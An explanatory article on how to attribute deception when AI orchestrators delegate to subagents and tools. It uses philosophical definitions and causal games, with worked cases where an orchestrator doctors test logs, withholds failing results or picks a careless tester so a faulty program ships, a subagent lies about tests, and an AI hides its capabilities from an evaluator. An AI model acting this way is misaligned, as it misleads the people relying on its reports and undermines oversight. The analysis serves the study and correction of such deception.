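# Attributing deception when AI agents direct other agents and use unwitting tools

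## What are orchestrators, subagents and unwitting tools, and how can deception pass between them?

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files or running commands. Many AI products now combine several agents. An orchestrator divides a task among subagents, which each carry out a part, and assembles their results, usually into a single answer for the user. When that answer is false and some part of the system had the correct information, it is not obvious who deceived whom. The falsehood may have started with the orchestrator or with a subagent, and an agent that believed it may have passed it on.

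*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models perform as orchestrators, describes the general arrangement. The orchestrator plans the task and creates subagents as the work proceeds. It gives each one a role, an underlying model, a set of tools and a local context, which is the text the subagent has to work from. The subagents can run at the same time, and they report back to the orchestrator, which combines their results. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely supported this pattern. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents for its Kimi K2.5 system and up to 300 for K2.6.

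An orchestrator can also delegate to something other than an AI agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that an advanced agent may hand a task to a specialist model with no notable agency, or to a human. Any of these can become an unwitting tool, meaning a program, model or person that produces or passes on a falsehood without knowing it is false. Examples are a log viewer that displays an altered file and a clerk who reads the file aloud, unaware that it was altered. The label describes a role in a single episode, so a subagent may be an unwitting tool in one task and a deceiver in the next.

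### From the request to the final answer

Anthropic documents each step for Claude Code, its programming assistant, and for the Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents on the same underlying software. A person types a request, such as to check a program before release. The main agent, an instance of the model Claude, compares the request with short descriptions of the available subagents to decide whether to delegate. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* includes a sample "test-runner" subagent that can run commands and is instructed to run tests, analyse the output and identify failures.

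Claude then writes the delegation message. Anthropic explains in the Claude Code documentation that even when the person names a subagent, which determines the one that runs, Claude still words its task. The subagent receives its own standing instructions, the delegation message, its tools and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the person's conversation with the orchestrator, the results of anything the orchestrator has already looked up, or the orchestrator's own instructions. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, so the orchestrator cannot hide from it anything already in that conversation.

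The subagent's file reads and test runs stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. Before the orchestrator reads the message, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates commands or system notices, and a header marks it as the subagent's words, without authority from the user. The scan never removes or rewords anything, and it does not check whether the report is true. The orchestrator may summarise the report in its answer, so a developer who wants the report word for word has to ask for that. Subagents can also direct their own subagents, by default down to three layers, so a finding from the lowest layer passes through three other agents before it reaches the person.

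| | Ordinarily sees | Ordinarily does not see |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Person | The request and the final answer | The delegation messages, the subagents' reports and the work behind them |
| Orchestrator | The conversation with the person, its own delegation messages, each subagent's final message | The logs, files and commands behind a subagent's message |
| Subagent | Its instructions, the delegation message and whatever it opens itself | The conversation with the person, the orchestrator's earlier findings, the final answer |

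Developers leave these gaps for the sake of efficiency. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the same feature in the company's Codex coding tool, explains that test logs, stack traces and exploration notes bury useful information if they flood the main conversation. Users can still open a subagent's transcript in Claude Code, or use a command to switch to a subagent's thread in Codex. But transcripts can take up a lot of an orchestrator's context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a session with four subagents in which two routine status checks pulled raw transcripts into the orchestrator's context, one of them tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long. Garg then wrote a standing rule against fetching a full transcript to answer a simple question. The rule is sensible, but it also means that nobody ordinarily compares a subagent's report with its transcript.

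Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats a Claude orchestrator as an operator or user for its Claude subagents, meaning a principal whose instructions they act on. The orchestrator should treat whatever the subagents return only as information to weigh, as it would a search result or a document. The constitution also allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. An orchestrator that follows this guidance can still unknowingly relay a falsehood. Either agent can also deliberately introduce one, because the orchestrator controls much of what a subagent knows when it starts, and the subagent controls most of what the orchestrator learns about the results.

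### Deceiving, lying and getting it wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Both the intention and the knowledge help distinguish deception from error. Someone who tells a friend that there is no lecture on Friday, wrongly believing it, causes a false belief without meaning to. Some philosophers call that deceiving, but many others keep the word for intentional cases and use "mislead" for the wider class. The narrower usage suits questions of attribution better, because the wider one makes every agent that relays a falsehood a deceiver and so does not distinguish between them.

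On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed, and it doesn't require a false statement or any statement at all. A subagent that skips the tests it expects to fail and then reports that every test it ran passed has told the truth, but it may still deceive; philosophers call this a palter. The traditional definition also implies that one cannot lie to something one takes to be a robot, although one can lie to people through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. Anything capable of having beliefs can be deceived. It is therefore slightly loose to say that one AI agent "lies" to another, but accurate to speak of one deceiving another if the second has beliefs.

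Whether AI agents have beliefs or intentions in the full human sense is disputed. For attribution, "the orchestrator knows of the fault" can mean only that information about the fault is available to it and that its choices respond to that information. Causal games, which are graphs of who decides what and on what information, make this definition precise.

Careless reporting can be close to deception. A subagent might report that a program works without ever running the tests. If it believes this, perhaps because similar programs have worked, it is careless and wrong, but it has not deceived anyone about the program. If it has no belief either way, whether it has deceived anyone depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with no belief about the condition of a bridge who convinces a woman that it is safe, when in fact it is dangerous. Under the traditional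 definition he does not deceive her, because he does not believe that the bridge is unsafe. He does deceive her under a variant from the philosopher Thomas Carson, which requires only that the deceiver does not believe what he gets the other person to believe. Often, though, the subagent's report also implies that somebody ran the tests, when its own record shows that nobody did. If it meant the orchestrator to believe that the tests were run, it deceived the orchestrator on that point under either definition.

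Researchers who study AI agents sometimes use a definition that avoids questions about belief. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, start from a user who sees only the final report, while the record of what the agent did remains a black box. Let *g* be the user's goal, *R* the final report, *τ* the full record of actions and observations, and Φ a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Deception occurs when

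Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

which is to say that the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. An agent that cannot download a document, writes a substitute itself and announces a successful download fits the formula well. So does an agent that honestly misreads a log, since the inequality contains no term for what the agent believed or intended. It detects a gap between report and record, and leaves open whether anyone made the gap deliberately.

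### Four ways to release a faulty program

Suppose a person must decide whether to deploy a program but cannot tell whether it is sound or faulty, so they ask an orchestrated system. The orchestrator has a subagent examine the test log, the subagent returns its finding, and the system reports that the program is sound. The person deploys it, and it turns out to be faulty. At least four sequences of events could have produced that report.

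The orchestrator may have doctored the log. Knowing of the fault, it deletes the failures and asks a subagent to summarise what is left. The subagent truthfully describes a log in which everything passes, and the orchestrator forwards the summary to the person. The subagent is an unwitting tool, close to what criminal lawyers call an innocent agent, and it is also a victim, because the orchestrator has given it a false belief. Its transcript contains nothing suspicious. The case is harder if the orchestrator alters nothing but hands over an old log from before the fault appeared. Some philosophers hold that a deceiver must bring about the misleading evidence. On their view, a man who writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England deceives the friend who believes it, but a man who gets his friend to read somebody else's book does not. Choosing the old log might therefore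 not count as deception on this view, though it plainly does on the traditional definition.

The subagent may instead have lied. In this case, the log is genuine and shows failures, but the subagent reports that all tests passed. The orchestrator sees only this final message, has no particular reason to doubt it, and repeats it to the person. The orchestrator is both a victim of the deception and an unwitting tool. The subagent never addressed the person and may know nothing about them. Whether it has also deceived them depends on what it was trying to bring about.

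Knowledge may instead be divided among the agents. One subagent reviews the code for style and notices the fault, but reports only on style because that was all it was asked about. Another runs a set of tests that never touches the faulty part and correctly reports that they pass. The orchestrator combines the two messages into a recommendation to deploy. Every agent believed what it reported, yet the system issued a falsehood even though one of its subagents had noticed the fault. An observer who treats the system as one agent will be tempted to call it a liar. The same messages could involve deception by an individual agent if the motives were different. If the reviewer kept quiet so that the person would go wrong, it deceived them on the account of the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who recognise deception by omission. If the orchestrator knew of the fault and kept the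 tester away from the faulty code to obtain a clean report, the orchestrator was the deceiver.

Finally, both agents may have known the report was false. The subagent sees the failures but reports success, and the orchestrator, which has found the fault for itself, passes the report on. Only the person is deceived. The two agents may have been working together, or the subagent may have been trying to fool an orchestrator that was already willing to mislead the person.

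### What depends on the answer

Developers correct a model's behaviour largely by training, so they have to choose which model to train. Moonshot, for example, trains the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour. Suppose a developer traces a faulty release to a subagent's false summary and penalises the subagent. If the subagent had accurately summarised the doctored log, the penalty discourages accurate summaries and leaves the agent that altered the log uncorrected. If the subagent lied and the developer penalises the orchestrator instead, the orchestrator may learn to check more, but the subagent continues to lie.

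An orchestrator and its subagents may run on the same model. In Claude Code, a custom subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. Retraining that model changes both roles, and "replacing the subagent" can only mean giving it another model, other instructions or other tools. If knowledge was split between agents without any intent to deceive, the remedy is not retraining for honesty but a better delegation message, one that asks the reviewer to report any fault it finds. Telling these cases apart requires records. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes users complaining that agents missed obvious information. The engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or failing tools were to blame until they added full tracing.

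Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to match their trust in an agent to its real capabilities. Delegators should also match their trust to the agent's honesty. If the orchestrator doctored a log, the person has reason to distrust the orchestrator, but the subagent's summaries are still as reliable as the logs it receives. If a subagent lied, the orchestrator should stop accepting that subagent's claims without evidence, and the person should ask why one message was enough to justify a release.

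Responsibility must ultimately rest with people or organisations. A human engineer who signs off a program expects to answer for it, and that expectation affects the decision to sign. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that when an autonomous AI system fails, the response happens outside the process that chose the action. Long chains of delegation make the responsible party harder to find. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent which carries out instructions without scrutiny becomes "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". The agents in one chain may also come from different suppliers. Claude Code, for example, accepts subagents from plugins, which other developers can write. If such a subagent lied about the tests, the first questions go to the plugin's author. If the orchestrator gave it a doctored log, the plugin worked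 as its author intended, and the questions go to whoever built or configured the orchestrator.

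## How does a causal game test whether one agent has deceived another?

Who deceived whom depends on what each agent believed and intended. A causal game uses a graph to represent a situation in which several agents make decisions, with arrows standing for causal influence. It turns questions about belief and intention into questions about behaviour, which have definite answers once someone has specified the graph and its numbers. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formal theory, which gives a causal reading to an older kind of graph, the multi-agent influence diagram.

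### The parts of a causal game

Chance variables are facts that no agent in the game chooses, such as whether a program is faulty. Decision variables are the agents' choices. Utility variables are payoffs, and each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its own. An arrow from a variable to a decision is an information link, meaning that the agent sees the variable's value before choosing. If the agent can't see the variable, the graph has no such arrow. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a firm's automated hiring system sees an applicant's education but not whether the applicant is lazy, so the graph has an arrow to the hiring decision from education but not from temperament. The release example has the same structure in its simplest form. Arrows run from the program's state to the AI system's report and from the report to the person's decision, but not from the program's state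 directly to the person's decision.

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe. Once every agent has a policy, the graph determines the probability of every outcome and each agent's expected utility. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, and an agent may deceive in only some of them.

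The game is causal because one can intervene in it, setting a variable to some value and working out what changes. Agents that learn of the intervention before they choose their policies can adapt to it, while agents that have already chosen keep their policies. The test for intention relies on adaptation because it involves working out which policy an agent would find worthwhile if some outcome were already guaranteed.

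### The tests for belief, intention and deception

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt published a definition of deception for causal games in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it briefly and applies it to two small games. Like the traditional philosophical definition, this definition requires both a false belief and an intention, but it defines belief and intention by what the agent would do.

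An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. For example, a person believes that a program is sound if they deploy it but would have held it back after seeing failed tests. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call this acceptance, to separate it from any claim about mental states. If an agent would act the same way in either case, its behaviour does not reveal a belief about the proposition.

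An agent intentionally causes an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other policy at least as good for the agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

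- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe the proposition.

The requirement about S's own belief excludes an agent that passes on an honest mistake. But S need not believe the opposite, and in this respect the definition is closer to Thomas Carson's variant than to the traditional one. S also does not have to say anything false, so both lying and paltering (misleading with true statements) can meet the definition.

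### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues work through a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

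Suppose the target attacks whenever the signaller retreats and never when it defends. The signaller can then expect the following from three possible policies.

| Signaller's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if no attack could come |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
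| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Always defending is the best of these. A weak signaller gives up the 1 it would get for retreating but avoids losing 2 from an attack. The target cannot improve on its own policy either, because against a signaller that always defends, it is right nine times in ten if it holds back and one time in ten if it attacks. The two policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

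When the signaller is weak, it defends and the target holds back. The target would also have held back if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The test for intention compares always defending with honesty. Always defending yields 2.9 and honesty yields 2.8, but if the target could not attack, honesty would yield 3 and the signaller would have no reason to defend when weak. The signaller therefore intends to prevent the attack. It also does not believe that it is strong. (The paper prints "weak" here, but the argument needs "strong", since that is what the target falsely believes.) All the conditions hold, so the weak signaller deceives the target.

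The signaller meets the condition on its own belief only because the definition requires the absence of a belief. It has seen that it is weak, but it defends whatever it sees, so on a strict reading its behaviour identifies no belief about its strength. An agent that had never observed its own strength would also meet the condition, so identifying deception depends mostly on the test for intention.

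The signal also should not change the target's belief, because a signaller that always defends is 90 per cent likely to be strong both before and after the target sees it defend. By defending, a weak signaller only avoids the retreat that would have revealed its weakness. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that some philosophers also count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception, and the verdict in the war game fits that wider usage.

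This game becomes a version of the release example if we relabel a strong signaller as a sound program, defending as reporting that the program is sound, and attacking as refusing to deploy it. An AI system that gains 2 from deployment and 1 from an accurate report does best by reporting every program as sound. If one program in ten is faulty, the person is still better off deploying the programs reported as sound, and would be until more than half were faulty. The system deceives the person each time it reports a faulty program as sound.

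Sahbane and colleagues also turned the definition into a procedure that checks its conditions in every setting, meaning every combination of values the chance variables can take. They used it during training as a shield that rejects a deceptive policy and keeps a safe one in its place. The signaller learned the honest policy with the shield but learned to deceive without it.

In the second game, the target bets on a number that only the signaller sees. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more by getting the target to bet on a particular wrong number. Even if the signaller lies on those occasions, the target does best to follow its reports, so a mostly reliable agent can lie occasionally and the target will still follow it. The shield prevented these lies too. A rival method removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. It produced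 honesty in the war game, but in the betting game the signaller learned nothing, because influencing the target is its only way to gain anything.

### Reasons, means and side effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed an earlier form of the test for intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The test compares the action with a reference set of alternatives, and the choice of set can change the result. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. The choice of alternatives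 also matters in the war game. If the signaller's only alternative were always retreating, ruling out an attack would raise the yield of that alternative to just 2.1, well short of 2.9, and the simple test would find no intention to prevent the attack.

The result also depends on how the graph divides outcomes into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the graph has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person intends his death. The same problem arises when an orchestrator shortens a long test log to save space and loses the failures in the process. It intends to remove the failures if the graph has a single variable for "short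 log without failures", but it may intend only the shortening if the log's length and the missing failures are separate variables.

In the 2018 account, an agent intends a value of a variable if it intends to affect that variable and the value is the best for it among those it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that an agent may then intend something it has no influence over. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that is rewarded for the time a user spends watching. It shows addictive content, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends only the "watching" that happens while the user is asleep, which it cannot bring about, and not the watching it does cause.

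Their own definition concerns particular outcomes in particular settings. Let *π* be the policy the agent follows and *π̂* an alternative from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in the present setting if there is a set of variables *Y*, including the one in question, and for each of them a set of settings *W*, with the present setting among those for that variable, such that

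E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π̂*, with *Y* held in *W* at the values *π* would give it],

and no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* satisfies the inequality. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in *Y* were already secure.

The clause about smaller choices is called subset-minimality, and it separates an agent's reasons from the other effects of its action. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would have been enough. If she were guaranteed all three whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be just as good, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her its newsletter, but leaving that out of *Y* changes nothing, so she does not intend to receive it. In another example from the same paper, Bob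 burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He foresaw the damage to the car, but it was a side effect, because he would have wanted the fire just as much if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

An agent intends the means it uses to reach its goal, but not the side effects. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could skip any of these steps if the step's result were already guaranteed. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes a false report only to win approval also intends the report's effect on the reader.

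Minimality also applies to settings, and the war game shows why. An honest signaller already avoids attack when it is strong, because it defends. Guaranteeing that the target won't attack when the signaller is weak is therefore enough to raise the honest policy's payoff from 2.8 to 3. So the signaller that always defends intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak.

The game also has a second equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only if the signaller defends. As in the first equilibrium, the target does not attack a weak signaller, falsely believing that it is strong. But a weak signaller that retreats acts as an honest one would, with the same result. The signaller needs its policy to prevent an attack only when it is strong, and in that case the target's belief is true. The second equilibrium therefore contains a false belief but no deception.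 A test that ignored settings would find deception in both equilibria.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. *W* is minimal, so it excludes any setting in which the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome, because dropping that setting would not affect the inequality. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

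They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to the agent's utility. The graph alone can therefore show that a subagent did not intend the person's decision, either because nothing the subagent does can affect that decision or because the decision makes no difference to the subagent's payoff. If the path exists, whether the subagent intended the decision also depends on the game's probabilities and payoffs.

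### Doubts about the definitions

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects to research that infers deception from outputs. A system could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, but nothing in it would select the concealment for its effect on anyone. The causal-game definition correctly does not count this as deception, because Sahbane and colleagues count as agents only systems that would adapt their policies if their actions affected the world differently, and the coin-tossing system would not.

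The example does show that one transcript can establish little. A language model usually picks each word fragment at random from a weighted range, so even a model that strongly favours the truth will occasionally state a falsehood. Intention is a property of the model's policy, which can be inferred only from its behaviour across many settings, including some in which a falsehood would gain it nothing. Shkolnikov suggests testing whether a model favours denying a trade that happened, which protects its gains, without similarly favouring a false confession to a trade that did not happen. Even a model that shows this pattern may be pursuing an aim that its prompt supplied, much as a person may read out a misleading script written by someone else. The formal tests take an agent's utilities as given, so they can establish that a subagent deceived without establishing whose idea it was.

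*AI Deception* (2025) proposes a functional definition of deception that does not require intention, based on whether a signal systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. It presents this as a complement to intention-based accounts, useful for detecting deception without presupposing mental states. The two approaches can disagree about a lie that happens to be true. Suppose an AI system misreads a log, concludes that a program is faulty, and tells a person that it is sound, which it is. The person's belief is true, so the causal game does not count this as deception. The functional definition may count it, because it is enough that the person's belief differs from the AI system's.

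Intention is the most contested part. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on a formal definition, and that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multi-agent systems, called the attempt "the road to hell". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a definition from legal philosophy, on which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Some agents learn purely by trial and error, without any model of their actions' consequences. Training can make such an agent choose whatever earns reward, but the paper concedes that saying it has beliefs about consequences may stretch the word "belief". The same doubt applies to Ward and colleagues' definition, which evaluates outcomes inside the agent's own causal model and so presupposes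 that the agent has one.

They also offer a version that an observer can apply by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every intervention and departs from the alternative only for a strict gain. Real agents do not meet this standard. In the war game, always defending beats honesty by only 0.1, so a signaller that settles for any policy within 0.1 of the best, as Hammond and colleagues allow, could follow either. If it defended when weak for no particular reason, the inequality would still hold and the definition would attribute to it an intention that it did not have.

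The definition of deception also has a gap. It requires that S intend T's decision and that T hold a false belief, but not that S contributed to that belief. Suppose an office rumour has convinced a person that a faulty program is sound. An AI system that knows about the fault mentions an approaching deadline to get the program deployed, and the person deploys it. This meets every condition, although the system said nothing about the program's quality. Chisholm and Feehan, who allow for deception by omission, might agree that the system deceived the person. On the traditional definition it did not, because it exploited a false belief that it had not caused.

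The standard theory also assumes that all the agents share a correct understanding of the game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops that assumption. In its example, a human is checking whether an AI system reports its capabilities truthfully. The human can see the capabilities and will deploy only an honest system. The AI system wrongly thinks that the human cannot see them and that the human wants to avoid deploying anything highly capable. If its capabilities are high, it hides them, and the human sees this and refuses to deploy it. These policies are not an equilibrium of the real game, because honesty would have got the system deployed. They are not an equilibrium of the game the AI system thinks it is playing either, because the human in that game would be deceived and deploy it, so an analyst who looked only at equilibria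 would not predict them.

Foxabbott and colleagues instead give each agent its own version of the game, including its version of what the others believe, and so on down to a finite depth. They then work upwards from the deepest level, finding a best response at each. The tests for belief and intention give a sensible result in their example. The AI system hides its capabilities with the intention of winning deployment, but it deceives nobody, because the human has no false belief about something they can plainly see.

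Ward and colleagues define intention only for an agent with a single decision, which is the limit that matters most for orchestrated systems. Choosing a whole policy at the outset can count as one decision, so the definition covers many trained systems, but the model has to treat other agents as fixed parts of the world. Sahbane and colleagues also hold the target's policy constant, and their games last only one step. An orchestrator decides what to show a subagent, how to word the task and what to pass on to the person. If an analyst treats these decisions as one choice of policy, the test shows whether the policy as a whole was aimed at getting the program released. To find out whether altering the log served that aim, the analyst also has to compare the policy with an otherwise identical one that leaves the log unaltered.

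## Who is the deceiver when an orchestrator misleads a person through an unwitting subagent?

In the first version of the release example, the orchestrator doctors a test log, a subagent honestly summarises the log in a report, and a person relies on the report and deploys a faulty program. The causal game has three decisions in a row. The orchestrator sees whether the program is sound and sends a log. The subagent sees only the log and writes a report. The person sees only the report and decides whether to deploy.

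Suppose the program is sound with probability 0.9. The orchestrator gains 2 if the person deploys and 1 if the log is accurate. The subagent gains 1 for a true report, and the person gains 1 for deploying a sound program or holding back a faulty one. The subagent reports what the log shows, and the person deploys if the report says "sound". The orchestrator can then expect:

- from always sending a clean log, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9
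- from always sending the true log, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

These figures are the same as the war game's, but with a subagent between the signaller and its target. Neither the subagent nor the person can do better by changing policy alone, since "sound" is right nine times in ten. Each one's expected payoff is 0.9, compared with 1 under an honest orchestrator.

When the program is faulty, as one in ten is, the orchestrator deceives the person for the same reasons that a weak signaller deceives its target. The person falsely believes that the program is sound, and the orchestrator, which does not believe this, doctors the log to get the program deployed.

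The orchestrator also deceives the subagent. The subagent writes "sound" but would have written "faulty" if it had seen the fault, so it holds the same false belief as the person. If the subagent were certain to write "sound", the orchestrator could send the true log, still get its deployment and collect 3. The orchestrator therefore intends the false report as a means, and it fools the person by fooling the subagent.

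The subagent deceives nobody, for two separate reasons. It believes what it writes, and it cannot have intended the person's decision, because that decision does not affect its payoff.

| Possible deceiver and target | Intends the target's decision? | Target falsely believes the program is sound? | Deceiver believes it too? | Deception? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Orchestrator and person | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
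| Orchestrator and subagent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subagent and person | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Replacing the subagent with a fixed program

If a simple program replaces the subagent and copies the log's result into the report, the orchestrator's payoffs stay the same. It still intends the false report as a means to deployment, and it deceives the person exactly as before. But the report is now a chance variable that depends only on the log, and a chance variable makes no decisions and has no beliefs. The orchestrator therefore deceives only the person, whereas before it also deceived the subagent.

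The logs and reports from the two versions could be identical. Sahbane and colleagues use a test of agency that asks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. By this test, the subagent is an agent and the copying program is not. Suppose someone swaps the two boxes on the report form, so that ticking the first box now records a fault. A subagent that gains from true reports and learns of the swap will tick the other box, while the copying program will tick the same box as before.

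Ward and colleagues tried a test of this sort on GPT-4. Posing as a user who feared a heart attack, they asked it whether to chew some aspirin, and it told them to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. They concede that it is unclear how far the word "policy" applies to a language model, whose replies can depend on small differences in wording.

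A subagent built on a language model will often adapt in this way, but perhaps not if its only instruction is to repeat the last line of a log. The same model can therefore be an agent in one delegated task and little more than a copying program in another. This difference affects whether the subagent was also deceived, but not whether the orchestrator deceived the person.

The orchestrator also can't excuse itself by saying that the subagent made its own decision. In a causal game, a decision in the middle of a chain transmits influence just as a mechanism does, provided that the decision depends on what came before. If the subagent would have written "sound" whatever the log showed, an orchestrator that knew this would have had no reason to doctor the log.

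### Foreseeing an error and wanting one

An orchestrator may foresee a false report without intending it. Suppose it gains 1 for sending a short log, because long logs fill up the subagent's context, and gains nothing from deployment. It knows that shortening the log will remove the failures, but it would still send the short log if the false report were certain anyway. So it does not intend the report, just as Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance, did not intend to destroy Alice's car. The person ends up with the same false belief and the same faulty program, but under the causal-game definition nobody has deceived them.

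This excuse fails if the orchestrator gains any amount *g* from deployment, however small. Shortening every log then yields 1 + *g*, and sending full logs yields 0.9*g*. If the saving in space were guaranteed either way, full logs would yield 1 + 0.9*g*, which is still less than 1 + *g*. The two policies are equal only if deployment is guaranteed as well. The orchestrator therefore intends both the saving in space and the deployment, and it deceives the person, even though it would have shortened the log just to save space. A developer who rewards an orchestrator for getting programs released gives it this kind of gain.

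Ward and colleagues' definition captures only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what the agent wants. Ward and colleagues cite an example from Hal Ashton, who has written on definitions of intent for algorithms, in which someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane indirectly intends the deaths. Widening the definition of deception in the same way would cover the orchestrator that knowingly strips out the failures to save space, but it would also cover an agent that sends an accurate report knowing that a hurried reader will almost certainly misread it.

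Wanting the outcome is not enough either. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an orchestrator that wants a faulty program released might delete some old files to save space, unaware that one of them holds the only record of the program's failures. It would then get the release it wanted without having deceived anyone.

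### Choosing a careless tester

An orchestrator can also leave the log unchanged and choose who reads it. Suppose it has a careful tester, which always finds the fault, and a careless one, which misses it eight times in ten. The orchestrator gains 1 for using the careful tester and, as before, 2 if the program is deployed. When the program is faulty, it gains 1 with the careful tester and an expected 1.6 with the careless one. If it sends faulty programs to the careless tester and the rest to the careful one, its expected gain overall is 2.86, compared with 2.8 if it always uses the careful tester.

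If the person were certain to deploy in the cases where the careless tester would miss the fault, always using the careful tester would yield 2.96. The orchestrator therefore intends those deployments and the mistaken reports that lead to them, even though the careless tester might have caught the fault. Ashton argues that an agent can directly intend a result that is merely foreseeable, since otherwise low odds of success would always be an excuse. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result.

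An agent can expect an error without intending it. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Similar reasoning applies to an orchestrator whose only available tester is careless, and to one that sends every program to the careless tester because it is cheap, as long as it gains nothing from deployment. If an orchestrator switches to the careless tester only when it knows of a fault, that pattern reveals its intent, but only to someone who can compare its choices across many programs.

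It is less clear whether the orchestrator also deceives the careless tester. The case meets all the conditions of the definition, which, as with the office rumour, do not cover where the false belief came from. But the tester had the genuine log and went wrong through its own carelessness. On the traditional definition, the orchestrator deceives the person and only exploits the tester.

### Giving true but selective context

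Selective context is hard to recognise because every delegation leaves out some information. Suppose the orchestrator has forty genuine test results, one of which records a failure, and gives the subagent only the other thirty-nine. The subagent reports that all thirty-nine tests passed, the orchestrator forwards the report, and the person deploys the program. Every statement in the chain is true. If the orchestrator gains 1 for a complete set of results, as it did for an accurate log in the earlier example, the calculation gives the same result and the orchestrator deceives the person. It also deceives the subagent if the subagent concludes that the program is sound, but not if the subagent correctly concludes only that these thirty-nine tests passed.

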